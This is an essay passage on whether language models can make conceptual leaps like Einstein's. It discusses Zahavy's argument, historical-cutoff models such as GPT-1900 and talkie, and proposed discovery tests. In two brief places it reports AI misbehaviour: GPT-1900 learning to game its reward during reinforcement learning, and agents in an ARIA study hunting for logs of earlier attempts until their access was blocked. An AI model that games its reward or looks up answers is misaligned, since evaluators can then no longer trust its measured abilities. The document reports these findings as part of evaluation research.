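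Misra thinks no language model trained on earlier physics could have done this. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind agrees in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) and tries to identify what such a model lacks.

### Zahavy's argument

Zahavy borrows a classification of inferences from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who illustrated it with a bag of beans.

| Inference | What we know | What we infer |
|---|---|---|
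| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from this bag | These beans are white |
| Induction | These beans are from this bag, and they are white | All the beans in this bag are white |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are white | These beans are from this bag |

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Abduction proposes an explanation, which may be wrong, since the beans could have come from somewhere else. Zahavy also counts inventing a new rule to explain a surprising result as abduction.

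Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and quickly getting better at deduction, but that neither could have produced general relativity. Induction needs data that the old theory fails to fit. Newton's theory fitted nearly all the data, so a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. It might have explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit by adding a planet, as astronomers did. Deduction needs premises, and Einstein's task was to find them. Zahavy concedes that a current model could plausibly derive the theory given Einstein's assumptions. It might even catch the mistake that led Einstein to reject nearly correct equations in 1913, which delayed him by two years.

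The most important assumption came from what Einstein called the happiest thought of his life. Newton's theory contains two kinds of mass. Gravitational mass, m_g, determines how strongly gravity pulls on a body, and inertial mass, m_i, determines how hard the body is to accelerate. If g is the strength of gravity, a falling body has the acceleration

a = (m_g / m_i) × g

Experiments had shown that inertial and gravitational mass are equal to within about one part in a billion, so all bodies fall at the same rate in a vacuum. Newton's theory doesn't explain why the two masses are equal.

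Suppose a physicist is in a windowless lift in deep space, and a rocket accelerates the lift upwards at 9.8 metres per second squared. She holds a hammer and a coin 1.5 metres above the floor and lets go. Nothing pulls on either of them, but the floor rises and hits both after 0.55 seconds. She would see the same thing in a lift standing on Earth, so she can't tell from such experiments which lift she is in. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, at least within a small region. An object's inertial and gravitational masses then have to be equal.

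Zahavy argues that Einstein reached this idea by imagining what an observer would feel, not by rearranging sentences. He calls this manipulative abduction, which means forming a hypothesis by acting on something, in this case an imagined scene. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can do ordinary abduction, like a doctor who picks the disease that best fits the symptoms. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes an example. The historian Mark Humphries asked GPT-6.2 Astra who had made an unsigned sketchbook from 1808. The model named a French aristocrat and found a reference to his travel journal in a 2014 dissertation, and Humphries confirmed the match from the handwriting and the route. But the aristocrat was already in the historical record, and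 Zahavy claims that a model can't invent an explanation that no text contains.

His remedy is a world model, a system that learns to simulate an environment. The agent has to be able to intervene in the simulation, for instance by cutting the lift's cable, so a program that only generates videos isn't enough. Zahavy mentions Genie, a DeepMind system that generates environments an agent can act in, as a step towards such a model. His paper therefore defends step 4 of the argument from fixed concepts in detail, with simulated experience in place of a body.

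### Was there really no error to find?

Zahavy's own history contains more clues to Einstein's theory than he accounts for in his argument. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was one of the best-measured facts in physics, and anyone could read about it. Suppose a Newtonian has no reason to expect a particular ratio between the two masses, so she considers every value from 0 to 2 equally likely. The chance that the ratio falls within a billionth of 1 is then one in a billion. A theory on which the ratio must be 1 makes the observation a billion times as likely, which offsets about 30 extra bits in the theory's length. The Newtonian could add the equality as a separate law, but that would make her theory longer too. So a learner that tried to compress everything physicists knew, rather than just the positions of the planets, would have had some reason to look for a theory like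 Einstein's.

Newton's theory of gravity also contradicted special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but special relativity doesn't allow any influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy thinks a current AI system could find contradictions like this in the scientific literature, much as it finds bugs in code. He adds that finding a problem is different from solving it. That is true, but it means the lack of a prediction error was not the obstacle.

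The argument from Einstein's imagination is also weaker than it looks. Einstein had never been in an accelerating lift in deep space. He worked out what would happen in one from facts about moving bodies that were already in physics books. He said that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, but the vectors inside a transformer aren't words either. And the way one man reached an idea need not be the only way to reach it.

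World models have the same problem as language models. They learn from recordings in which gravity behaves almost exactly as Newton said. If a lack of prediction errors leaves a language model with nothing to learn from, it does the same to a world model. Zahavy could answer that an agent in a world model can try things nobody has recorded, but so can a language model with a code interpreter. A program that drops objects of different masses in an accelerating lift would take about ten lines. The hard part is thinking of this experiment among the many possible ones, and recognizing that the result is more than a coincidence.

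Zahavy hasn't shown that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump. He offers no proof, and his evidence that they struggle with basic arithmetic comes from papers published in 2024. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), an article on scientific judgement, uses the same sketch by Einstein of how discovery works, but says that AI systems now contribute at every step, which would include the jump. A contribution can be small, though, and none of these replies shows that a language model would have had Einstein's idea. Physicists read for two centuries that inertial and gravitational mass were equal, and hardly any of them treated it as a clue.

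### The Einstein test

We can't settle this by asking a current model to discover general relativity, because all of them have read about it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on texts up to 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with the theory that Einstein completed in 1915. This is a version of what AI researchers call the Einstein test. A careful version would go like this:

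1. Experts pick a past breakthrough, and the developers don't know which one.
2. The experts collect what people knew before it and remove everything later. The system may train only on this collection.
3. They tell the system which problems scientists were trying to solve at the time.
4. The system can ask for the result of any experiment that was feasible then, and the experts supply it.
5. The system passes if its theory is equivalent to the historical one, or better.

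The third step requires care because a hint can contain most of the discovery. Asking the system to "find a better theory of gravity" reveals little, but asking it to "explain why inertial and gravitational mass are equal" directs it to the clue that nearly everyone had overlooked.

To test for the jump, the texts would also have to end before Einstein's 1907 article, in which he published his idea about gravity and acceleration. In 1911 he used that idea to predict that the Sun's gravity bends starlight. A model trained on the German physics journals up to 1911 would therefore already have the idea that Zahavy considers out of reach. It would still have to find the right equations, but Zahavy thinks current models could plausibly do that.

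A pass would be strong evidence against the argument from fixed concepts, but a failure would be much weaker evidence for it. NewsNowGR's Greek article *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports Elon Musk's objection that the test defines superintelligence rather than general intelligence, since Einstein was an exception among people. He has a point, because almost every physicist alive in 1907 would have failed, including many who knew all the relevant facts.

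### Models trained on old books

Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes the psychologist Adam Mastroianni's prediction of how such tests would turn out. He imagines a very smart AI in ancient Greece, trained on all human knowledge. Asked how to land on the moon, it replies that this is impossible because the moon is a god. Mastroianni underestimates how much disagreement old texts contain. In the fifth century BC, the Greek philosopher Anaxagoras taught that the moon was made of earth, and a model's Greek training texts would probably mention his view. The model still couldn't explain how to build a rocket, which no Greek of the time could do either.

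Several groups have now pre-trained language models on old texts alone. Michael Hla's GPT-1900 comes closest to an attempt at the Einstein test. It has 3.3 billion weights and learned from about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the description of one version, Hla then trained it on physics texts and sample conversations. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, he gave the model descriptions of experimental results that 19th-century physics couldn't explain, and it had to identify what was wrong with the old theory.

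One of these results was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy, and whether any come out at all depends on the colour. If light were simply a wave, a brighter beam should throw them out with more energy. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light arrives in packets, or quanta, each with an energy proportional to its frequency. An electron needs about 2.3 electronvolts of energy to leave sodium. A quantum of blue light carries about 2.8, which is enough to release one, but a quantum of red light carries only about 1.9, so even a very bright red lamp releases none.

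Hla reported that the model sometimes said that light consists of definite quantities of energy, the central idea of Einstein's explanation. Hla also found that the model learned to game its reward. Modern knowledge could have reached the model in several ways after pre-training, so the statement is less striking than it would be from a model that had read nothing written after 1900. Hla chose the experiments in the prompts with hindsight, from the thousands that physicists had done by then. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sample conversations for GPT-1900 contained answers that modern language models had written freely.

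The reward could also give the model the idea of quanta, because the judge that scored its answers was a modern language model, whose own training data covers quantum theory. If the judge gives higher scores to answers that mention packets of energy, training on those scores pushes the model towards quanta. A single judgement of right or wrong conveys at most one bit, but training involves thousands of them. To count as a discovery, the idea would have to appear before any training on these scores, or the judge would have to score only things that a physicist in 1900 could have checked, such as whether the theory fits the measurements.

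The largest of these models in the spring of 2026 was talkie-1930, as far as its makers knew. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion weights that they trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931. They tested whether it could learn to program, although it has no knowledge of digital computers. The prompt contained some examples of programs in the language Python, and the model had to write another one. In one case it saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the function that decodes it. Only the central expression matters here:

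```
Encode (given):      chr(((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))
Decode (talkie's):   chr(((ord(ch) - 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))
```

The first line turns "a" into "f", and the second turns "f" back into "a". Talkie changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues consider this change a hint that Talkie understands inverse functions.

This is weak evidence. The model had 100 attempts at each problem. If it made this change in only 2% of its attempts, there would be an 87% chance of at least one correct answer. Even if it did understand, old books explain both ciphers and subtraction, so the model applied a familiar idea in an unfamiliar notation. All its correct programs were either single simple lines or small changes to the examples. It did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, although the old-text models improved slowly as they got bigger.

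Levine and colleagues also found that later knowledge had leaked into the training data. A smaller version of talkie could name the US president in 1936 and some of the laws he signed. The larger version contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

Luo and colleagues tried harder to prevent this with their own model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.2 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes, and built the sample answers almost entirely from words in the historical sources. The model still contained information about the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to journals and other series that began before 1913. The catalogue dated each series by its first volume, so the filter missed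 later volumes.

Even a small leak of modern text can ruin the test. If 0.001% of TypewriterLM's training text were modern, it would contain 540,000 modern tokens, or about five books, one of which could be about physics. Leaks mainly cast doubt on successes, since a failure still counts if the model had some modern knowledge.

### Why the failure of a small model shows little

None of these models has discovered relativity, but they also do badly at much easier tasks. Luo and colleagues gave them a multiple-choice test of grade-school science, on which guessing gets about 25%. They also asked chat versions of the models about historical events before each model's cutoff. An answer counted only if it gave the right year and a correct fact that wasn't in the question.

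| Model | Texts up to | Weights | Harder science questions | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% | 34.5% |

Qwen3-4B, a recent model with only 4 billion weights, got 51.6% on the same science questions. Some of the gap may come from the questions' modern wording. But three of the four historical models scored close to chance, and we wouldn't expect a person who scored that low to reform physics.

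A model with 13 billion weights would almost certainly fail to discover relativity even if a much larger transformer could do it. The smaller model's failure is therefore hardly any evidence that no transformer of any size can.

It will be hard to train a much better historical model, because people in 1907 had written far less than is on the web today, and most of it survives only on paper. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts performed only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. In April 2026 they estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Nobody thinks the original ChatGPT could do original physics, even though its training data included physics textbooks.

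### Research problems with new answers

Researchers can also test a model on problems whose solutions appeared after its training, rather than removing modern knowledge from it. In an early abstract for *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues proposed restating landmark discoveries as puzzles without their usual terminology, though a model might still recognise a famous discovery. The full version (2025) uses recent AI research instead.

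The researchers took 1,214 papers from the 2025 ICLR conference and used a language model to rewrite each abstract as a description of the problem without its solution. Another model then proposed a method, and other language models critiqued it and returned it for revision until they accepted it. For 70 to 74% of the problems, the best solver, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, produced a method that a judge considered feasible and complete. Only 17 to 19% of its methods matched the published one. Twenty human experts also compared proposals for 2026 papers with the published solutions, without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they judged the model's proposal better at solving the problem in 73.5% of comparisons and more original in 65.2%.

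Mishra and colleagues infer that the models solve problems rather than recall solutions. However, a model's method can differ from the published one because it is more conventional. For one problem, the published solution came from research on networks that imitate the electrical pulses of nerve cells, while the models suggested well-known statistical techniques. Nobody carried out the proposals, and it is much easier to write a convincing plan than to find one that works. The experts agreed only slightly better than chance about which proposals would solve the problem.

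The most informative result is the failure of two models on one of the papers, which was about making AI agents faster when each step has to wait for the one before. The paper's solution came from computer processors, which guess what a program will do next, start working on it, and throw the work away if the guess was wrong. An agent can do the same with its next step. The two models instead suggested storing earlier results and converting the software to a faster format. Their training data almost certainly covered how processors guess ahead, since any textbook on the subject does, so they had the concept but failed to apply it. Mishra and colleagues found this repeatedly when a solution required an analogy from another field. The models they tested were well behind the best available even in 2025, so newer ones may do better.

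*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turns 30 neuroscience papers into something like a text adventure to test how agents do research step by step. The agent reads a research question, suggests a subtopic, designs a study, reads the result, and then decides whether to continue, repeat the study or draw a conclusion. The best agents explored only about a third of the subtopics. GPT-5 did slightly worse with its highest reasoning setting than with its lowest.

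Every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its training cutoff. Cui suggests that the models interpolate within their existing knowledge and struggle with new science. But a model may do better on older papers because it has memorized their findings. Its score on newer papers would then accurately measure its ability, and the gap would not show that novelty makes it worse. The sample is also small, and post-cutoff papers may be harder for other reasons. The game also makes originality difficult, because it accepts only suggestions that resemble what the paper's authors did, and an agent with a better idea gets a hint to do something else.

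In some runs, Cui replaced real results with false ones to see whether the agents would become suspicious and repeat the study. When models judged whether the false results were valid in isolation, many were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. In the middle of a project they sometimes did even worse. Neuroscientists might have trouble too, since the false results had to be plausible. But the drop during a project is worrying, because a scientist who is too committed to her current explanation will overlook the observation that should make her abandon it.

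### Old problems and new theories

IO+ reports that in 2026 Google DeepMind's systems independently solved nine open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which were 56 years old. The systems combined language models with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. We therefore don't need to trust the model or the company that the proofs are valid, although a person still has to check that the formal statement matches what Erdős meant. These proofs show that, at least for systems that can check their own attempts, Popular Science is wrong to say that language models can't write about breakthroughs that haven't happened yet because there is no literature about them.

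It is harder to say whether such proofs contain new concepts. Erdős posed the problems in terms that mathematicians already used, and a proof may just combine known techniques in a new way. In Boden's terms, this would be combination or exploration, not transformation. But people have also invented concepts while answering somebody else's question. Around 1830 Évariste Galois developed the idea of a group while studying which equations have solutions that can be written with roots, a question that mathematicians had worked on for centuries. A proof checker can't tell whether a model has done something similar, so mathematicians have to read the model's proof and look for a new definition that is useful elsewhere.

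The same applies to OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and has a million-dollar prize. NewsNowGR calls this a huge milestone but argues that it doesn't pass the Einstein test. It quotes the writer Giorgos Evangelopoulos, who says that AI systems find the needle after someone else has built the barn and told them where to look. This fairly describes who framed the problem, but it doesn't explain how the solution was found, and that step could involve a new concept. In November, Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) mentioned a new claim that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem about prime numbers. Until someone has verified the proof, the claim isn't evidence of what models can do.

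Physics has no equivalent of Lean. As Science 2.0 explains, a theory can be mathematically flawless and still not describe our universe. General relativity gave the right value for the drift in Mercury's orbit, but astronomers had known it for decades. It also predicted that the Sun would bend starlight twice as much as a Newtonian estimate suggested, and observers confirmed this during an eclipse in 1919.

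On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity, written with a great deal of help from GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+, he claims to get finite answers from calculations that normally give infinity, and to recover Einstein's equations at low energies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the perseverance behind the preprint, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems caused by the AI, and the mathematician Peter Woit called it a publicity stunt. OpenAI also provided the computing power, so it has a stake in the result.

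If the theory held up, it would be a much better candidate for a new concept than the Erdős proofs. But a person chose the problem, and it would be hard to tell whether the main idea came from a person or the model. The project used about 400 million tokens, roughly as much text as 3,000 books. Someone would have to find where the idea first appeared in the conversations and check what Chandrasekaran had written just before it.

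Models are already very good at physics problems that someone else has defined. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems. In some cases where the model disagreed with the experts, the experts rechecked their own solutions and found mistakes. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes a study in which researchers at Yale and elsewhere examined 250 model answers that had been marked wrong on physics tests. Only 12 contained real physics errors. Most of the rest had been marked wrong because of faulty questions, reference answers or grading.

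John Sous, one of the Yale physicists, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. He says interesting physics begins when physicists come across something confusing and build a model to explain it, and that it isn't clear yet whether AI can carry out that whole process. Sous places the limit roughly where Zahavy does, but treats it as an open question.

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that AI is moving away from this kind of work. People first learned to predict patterns, then found laws such as Kepler's, and only later built theories such as relativity on general principles. AI research in physics started with programs that search for equations, but its recent successes are systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and GraphCast, which predicts the weather. These systems are very accurate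 but don't explain much. This trend may reflect what developers want more than what AI can do, since an accurate weather forecast is useful even if nobody understands how it was produced. Shalyt and colleagues themselves suggest that AI systems could acquire the skills that led to relativity, such as using symmetry and simplicity to build a theory before there are experiments to test it.

Models can also choose their own questions. Sky News Arabia describes a researcher who asked ChatGPT and Claude for ideas in high-energy physics, then let them pick a topic and write a paper together. The models had a draft within hours, but people needed weeks to check it. The physicist Suvrat Raju thinks current models lack scientific taste, the ability to pick a question worth investigating. Einstein's taste was unusual even among physicists, and in 1907 his colleagues could reasonably have told him that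 there was nothing wrong with the existing theory of gravity.

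## What evidence would separate the positions?

A small model's failure to discover relativity is consistent with every position on whether language models can be generally intelligent. To separate the positions, researchers need experiments whose results would depend on which position is correct.

The table shows what each position predicts for four experiments. The first experiment has two rows, one for each half. "Matches people" means the model solves about as many problems as people do under the same conditions. The column "None of the three" gives the predictions of someone who thinks current methods already produce models as good as people at new problems.

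| Experiment | In-principle claim | Architectural claim | Practical claim | None of the three | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New puzzles, frozen weights | Fails | Fails at every size | Mostly fails now, improves with training | Matches people | In-principle and architectural |
| Same puzzles, updated weights | Fails | May succeed | May succeed | Matches people, with little gain from updating | Architectural and practical |
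| Learning from text or from interaction | Both fail | Text fails, interaction may succeed | Both weak now, either may improve | Both match people | In-principle and practical, for today's models |
| Invented world with a missing quantity | Fails | Fails at every size | Often fails now, less often later | Matches people | In-principle and architectural |
| Sealed historical cutoff | Fails | Fails at every size | Fails now, may succeed later | A large model sometimes succeeds | In-principle and architectural |

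A failure by today's models is compatible with the first three positions in every row, so it can't show which of them is right. To distinguish the architectural claim from the practical one, researchers have to repeat the test with larger and better-trained models and see whether the success rate rises. Only a success by some other kind of computer system, such as one with changing weights, could refute the in-principle claim without also refuting the architectural claim.

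### Frozen and updated weights

For this experiment, researchers need a few hundred puzzles that a private program generated after the model's training ended. They run the model on each puzzle in four ways, always from the same starting weights:

1. The model reads the puzzle's solved examples, reasons in writing and gives one answer.
2. An algorithm first adjusts the weights on those examples. The model then does the same as in run 1, and the researchers restore the old weights.
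3. The weights stay frozen, but the model gets as much extra computation for reasoning as the adjustment used.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights on examples from a different puzzle.

Run 3 shows whether extra computation explains the benefit of updating, and run 4 shows whether practice with the format does. The results would count against the architectural claim if the frozen model matches people and updating adds little. They would count against the opposing view if the frozen model scores near zero at every size while the updated one solves the same puzzles.

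Akyürek's group and others have compared frozen and updated weights, but not with all these controls. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) also points out that some methods train on examples from the test puzzles along with the ordinary training puzzles, so the model begins adapting to the test before the test starts. The study avoids this problem by adapting to each test puzzle separately.

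*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) predicted that test-time training would be the main way for language models to improve on tasks outside their pre-training. This was partly right. Test-time training produced the top contest scores in 2024 and 2025, according to *ARC Prize 2025*, but leading commercial models have since done at least as well with frozen weights.

### Acting and watching

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein harnessed kittens in pairs. One kitten walked around, and its movements carried the other along in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked learned to see properly.

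Researchers could do something similar with three copies of a language model, all pre-trained on the same text. The first copy learns by acting in a simulated workshop, where it gives commands and reads the results. The second trains on a complete record of those sessions, in the same order and with the same number of weight adjustments. The third trains on an equal amount of human writing about workshops. The second and third also get extra training to match the computation that the first uses to choose actions. The researchers then freeze all three and test them on new problems. The test should include predictions as well as actions, because the first copy has had practice giving commands.

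If all three copies do equally well, and about as well as people, that counts against step 4 of the argument from fixed concepts. If only the copy that acted succeeds, and this remains true for larger models, defenders of text-trained models have a serious problem. If the copy that read the record also succeeds, the useful information came from the workshop, but the learner didn't have to act to get it. A critic who relies on step 3 alone would expect all three copies to fail, since their weights are frozen during the test.

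Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the kitten experiment on networks that play Atari games. One network learned by playing, while a second, passive network learned from the same data. The passive network did badly in all but the easiest games. It got worse even when it started as an exact copy of a good player and then learned from that player's games. The researchers think that a passive network overrates moves that are rare in its data, and that the error goes uncorrected because the network never tries them. The passive network did relatively better when the active one made more random moves, which suggests that richer data can replace some of the benefit of acting. These small networks had no language, though, and playing a game badly is different from lacking a concept. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based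 RL* (2025) adds a comparison with an agent that has the whole record from the start.

The closest work with language models does not support step 4. BabyLM is a competition to train models on no more than 100 million words, roughly as many as a child encounters. It used to have a separate track for models that learned through interaction. In one of the sample methods in *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025), a small model completed passages over 20 rounds and learned from corrections. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry in the interaction track beat the models in the main text track. But "interaction" here means feedback from another language model, not from a world, and the organisers don't limit computation.

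*SIMA 2* (2025) seems to support the critics, because two Gemini models without training on actions succeeded at only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in simulated worlds. But the comparison did not match the models on data or computation, and the Gemini models may have failed because they were bad at using the controls.

### A world with a missing quantity

Suppose a simulated world contains blocks that differ in colour, size and weight. Each block has a hidden number, which starts at zero and rises by one whenever someone turns the block over. When two blocks touch, both their numbers change to the average of the two. A block floats if its number is at least 3.

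A block that someone has turned over four times floats. If it touches a fresh block, both blocks' numbers become 2 and both sink. Turning either one over again makes it float. Colour, size and weight don't predict which blocks float, and a solver who concludes that blocks float after three turns will be wrong as soon as blocks touch. She has to think of something like a charge that a block can store and pass on.

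The instructions describe the blocks and the possible actions but don't hint at a hidden quantity. The solver may carry out 20 experiments and then has to predict the results of 20 longer sequences. Only the first set of predictions counts. Researchers should build many such worlds with different rules, plus two comparison versions of each: one that displays the hidden quantity, and one that has no hidden quantity, to identify solvers that always invent one.

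If models match people at this, that would be strong evidence against step 3. If people do well and models do well only when the number is shown, that would strongly support the critics, especially if larger models do no better.

In *Unsatz*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) come close to this design. They generated 80 simulated systems from private random seeds. In one, two animal populations compete through two food stores that the language model can't see. The model chooses experiments within a limited budget, then submits equations that have to predict how the system behaves under conditions it never tested. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the other seven models each solved between 17 and 24.

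Hidden quantities accounted for only a minority of the models' failures on the harder systems. In one large group of systems, the models succeeded in 71% of attempts when nothing was hidden and in 23% when something was. But when four of the models tried 18 of the harder systems again with every hidden quantity displayed, their successes rose only from 8 to 17 out of 72. The models often worked out how many hidden quantities there were but wrote the wrong equations for them, which fits the practical claim better than a fixed stock of concepts.

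Unsatz is easier than the world of blocks in one important way. Its modelling language has a standard way to declare a hidden quantity, so the solver doesn't need to think of that possibility itself. Of the 230 successful sets of equations, 25 contained a different number of hidden quantities from the real system, so good predictions don't prove that the solver found the intended concept, although an equally good alternative should count as a success.

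In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put models in a simulated room with one altered law of physics, for example that two balls rise when they are close together, and let them explore without a task. Astra identified the law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did. Astra's rate rose to 28.6% when the researchers told it to look for a law and gave it a clue, so part of the difficulty was noticing that there was something to investigate. In a room with normal physics, a judge rejected 36% of reports for false or unsupported claims.

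Familiar ideas can also cause errors. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, described invented physics in everyday language. In a world where force determines an object's speed instead of its acceleration, three models older than Astra passed 6 of 15 trials. In a more complicated world, they passed none. There, they nearly always predicted the right direction of change but often got the amount wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics.

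### A large model that knows only the past

The Einstein test would be more informative with a much larger model, stricter exclusion of later texts from its training data, and a judge that can't reveal the answer. To test whether the model can come up with general relativity, developers would train it on texts up to the end of 1906 and then freeze it so that no score can influence it.

One copy of the model would get a list of the physics problems of Einstein's day. A second copy would also get his idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. This comparison tests Zahavy's claim that the idea is the part a model can't supply. If the copy with the idea fails, the model is too weak and the other copy's failure means little. If the copy without the idea succeeds, Zahavy is wrong. If only the copy with the idea succeeds, and larger models show the same pattern, he has a strong case.

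The test should also include problems that existing theory can solve. In 1846, astronomers correctly explained a drift in the orbit of Uranus by an unknown planet, Neptune. A model with a training cutoff before then should be given that problem. Otherwise, a model that proposes new physics for every unexplained drift could do well on the test because of Mercury, whose orbit did require new physics.

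Physicists, rather than a modern language model, would judge the final theory. They would calculate what it implies for agreed measurements, such as Mercury's extra drift of 43 arcseconds per century and the bending of starlight by 1.75 arcseconds at the edge of the Sun. Anyone questioning the model being tested would read from a script that experts had approved beforehand.

It is hard to prove that no text from after the cutoff got into a model's training data. Luo and colleagues measured how well their model and others like it predicted descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The predictions began to get worse around the cutoff, as they should if no later text got in. But such a change proves little on its own, according to *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese. Other models of old Chinese text showed a similar change around 1840, whether or not their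 training data ended then.

Telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date is cheaper, but it doesn't work well enough. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that the best instructions worked about 90% of the time on simple questions about whether an event had happened. On questions about what would follow from a situation, asking GPT-4o to think step by step cut its success rate from about 50% to 25%. A discovery test requires this second kind of reasoning.

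The other method is to disguise the discovery. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to choose which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence instead of patching the old theory. It was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% without them, compared with 50% for guessing. But it always got relativity right, even in disguise, because the formula is recognisable.

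### Controls

All four experiments need evidence that the problems are absent from the training data. A private problem generator provides better evidence than a publication date, which Cui calls only an approximate criterion. Researchers should also search the training data for close copies, where developers allow it, and isolate each run. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes agents that looked for logs of earlier attempts instead of rediscovering the rules of an invented world, so ARIA had to block their access.

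People should take the same test as the model, with the same instructions, the same number of experiments and only one submission. The researchers should decide whom to recruit before testing begins, and should report the share who succeed. Otherwise a model might be faulted for failing at something that hardly anyone can do, or might seem to match people who had only a fraction of its information.

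Researchers should report every attempt, with its cost and computing time. They should publish their predictions and grading rules before the first run. Zhang fixed his criteria in advance, used two language models as judges and sent cases to a human when the judges disagreed too much. This is a sensible precaution, since he found that a judge could be reliable for one invented world and unreliable for another.

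### How much should a result change our minds?

Suppose someone considers the architectural claim as likely as its denial. She thinks a model has a 5% chance of passing a test like the one with the blocks if the claim is true, because it might guess well or the world might not require a new concept after all. If the claim is false, she puts the chance at 40%. All the numbers here are invented. If the model passes, her probability for the claim becomes

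(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.025 / 0.225 ≈ 11%

If it fails, the probability rises only to 61%, because she thought a failure was likely anyway.

The 40% may be the average of two conflicting views that she considers equally likely. Today's models have a 10% chance of passing on the practical claim, and a 70% chance on the optimistic view that they are already as good as people. A pass then also lowers her confidence in the practical claim, from 25% to 11%. A failure raises it slightly, to 29%, and lowers her confidence in the optimistic view from 25% to 10%.

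Now suppose the answer may have leaked into the training data, and that a model with access to the answer passes 90% of the time whether or not the architectural claim is true. With a leak probability of L, the chance of a pass is 0.05 × (1 − L) + 0.90 × L if the claim is true and 0.40 × (1 − L) + 0.90 × L if it is false.

| Probability of a leak | Architectural claim after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11% |
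| 1% | 13% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 50% | 42% |

Even a 20% chance of a leak therefore weakens the evidence a lot. Repeated attempts have a similar effect. ARIA reported the best of three runs in each world. If a pass means at least one success in three independent runs, it lowers the probability of the claim to 15% instead of 11%. With 20 runs, a pass lowers it only to 39%.

### How each side can avoid losing

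A critic can nearly always find that a model's solution combined things the model had read about, and conclude that the problem was "not truly new". The same argument works against people's discoveries. Kimuya and colleagues define what a model has learned by the contexts in its training data "or its typical continuations". Unless they say beforehand which continuations are typical, they can count any success as typical, so their prediction that their limits show when failures are "inevitable" is less firm than it sounds.

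Defenders of language models can blame every failure on bad prompting. Sometimes they are right, as better harnesses showed on ARC-AGI-3, but there is always another prompt to try, so failures can't rule this explanation out. They can also say that the next model will succeed, which no test of the current model can refute.

Both sides could prevent this by signing an agreement before the test. Critics would inspect the problems, certify them as new in kind, and say what success rate would make them give up their claim. Defenders would choose the model, prompt, harness and number of attempts, after practising on similar problems. If they later blamed the prompt, they could try a better one, but only on fresh problems. Defenders would also name a model size or a date after which they would count continued failure as evidence against their position.

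The agreement should also define a leak, or critics could treat every correct answer as proof of one. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) counts an answer as leaked only if it contains the exact name of something released after the cutoff and the model couldn't have invented that name independently. This strict rule protects models that reach the right answer without a leak, but it would miss a model that had read the idea and left out the name.

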